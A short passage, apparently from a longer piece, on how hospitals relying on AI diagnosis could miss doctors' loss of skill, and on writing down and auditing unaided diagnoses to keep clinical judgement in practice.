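A hospital that tracks only results with AI could therefore overlook the loss of skill for years. Writing down a diagnosis before asking the AI would help here too, because it gives a doctor regular practice in reasoning unaided. Comparing a sample of these first diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have would also show whether the doctor's own judgement is holding up.
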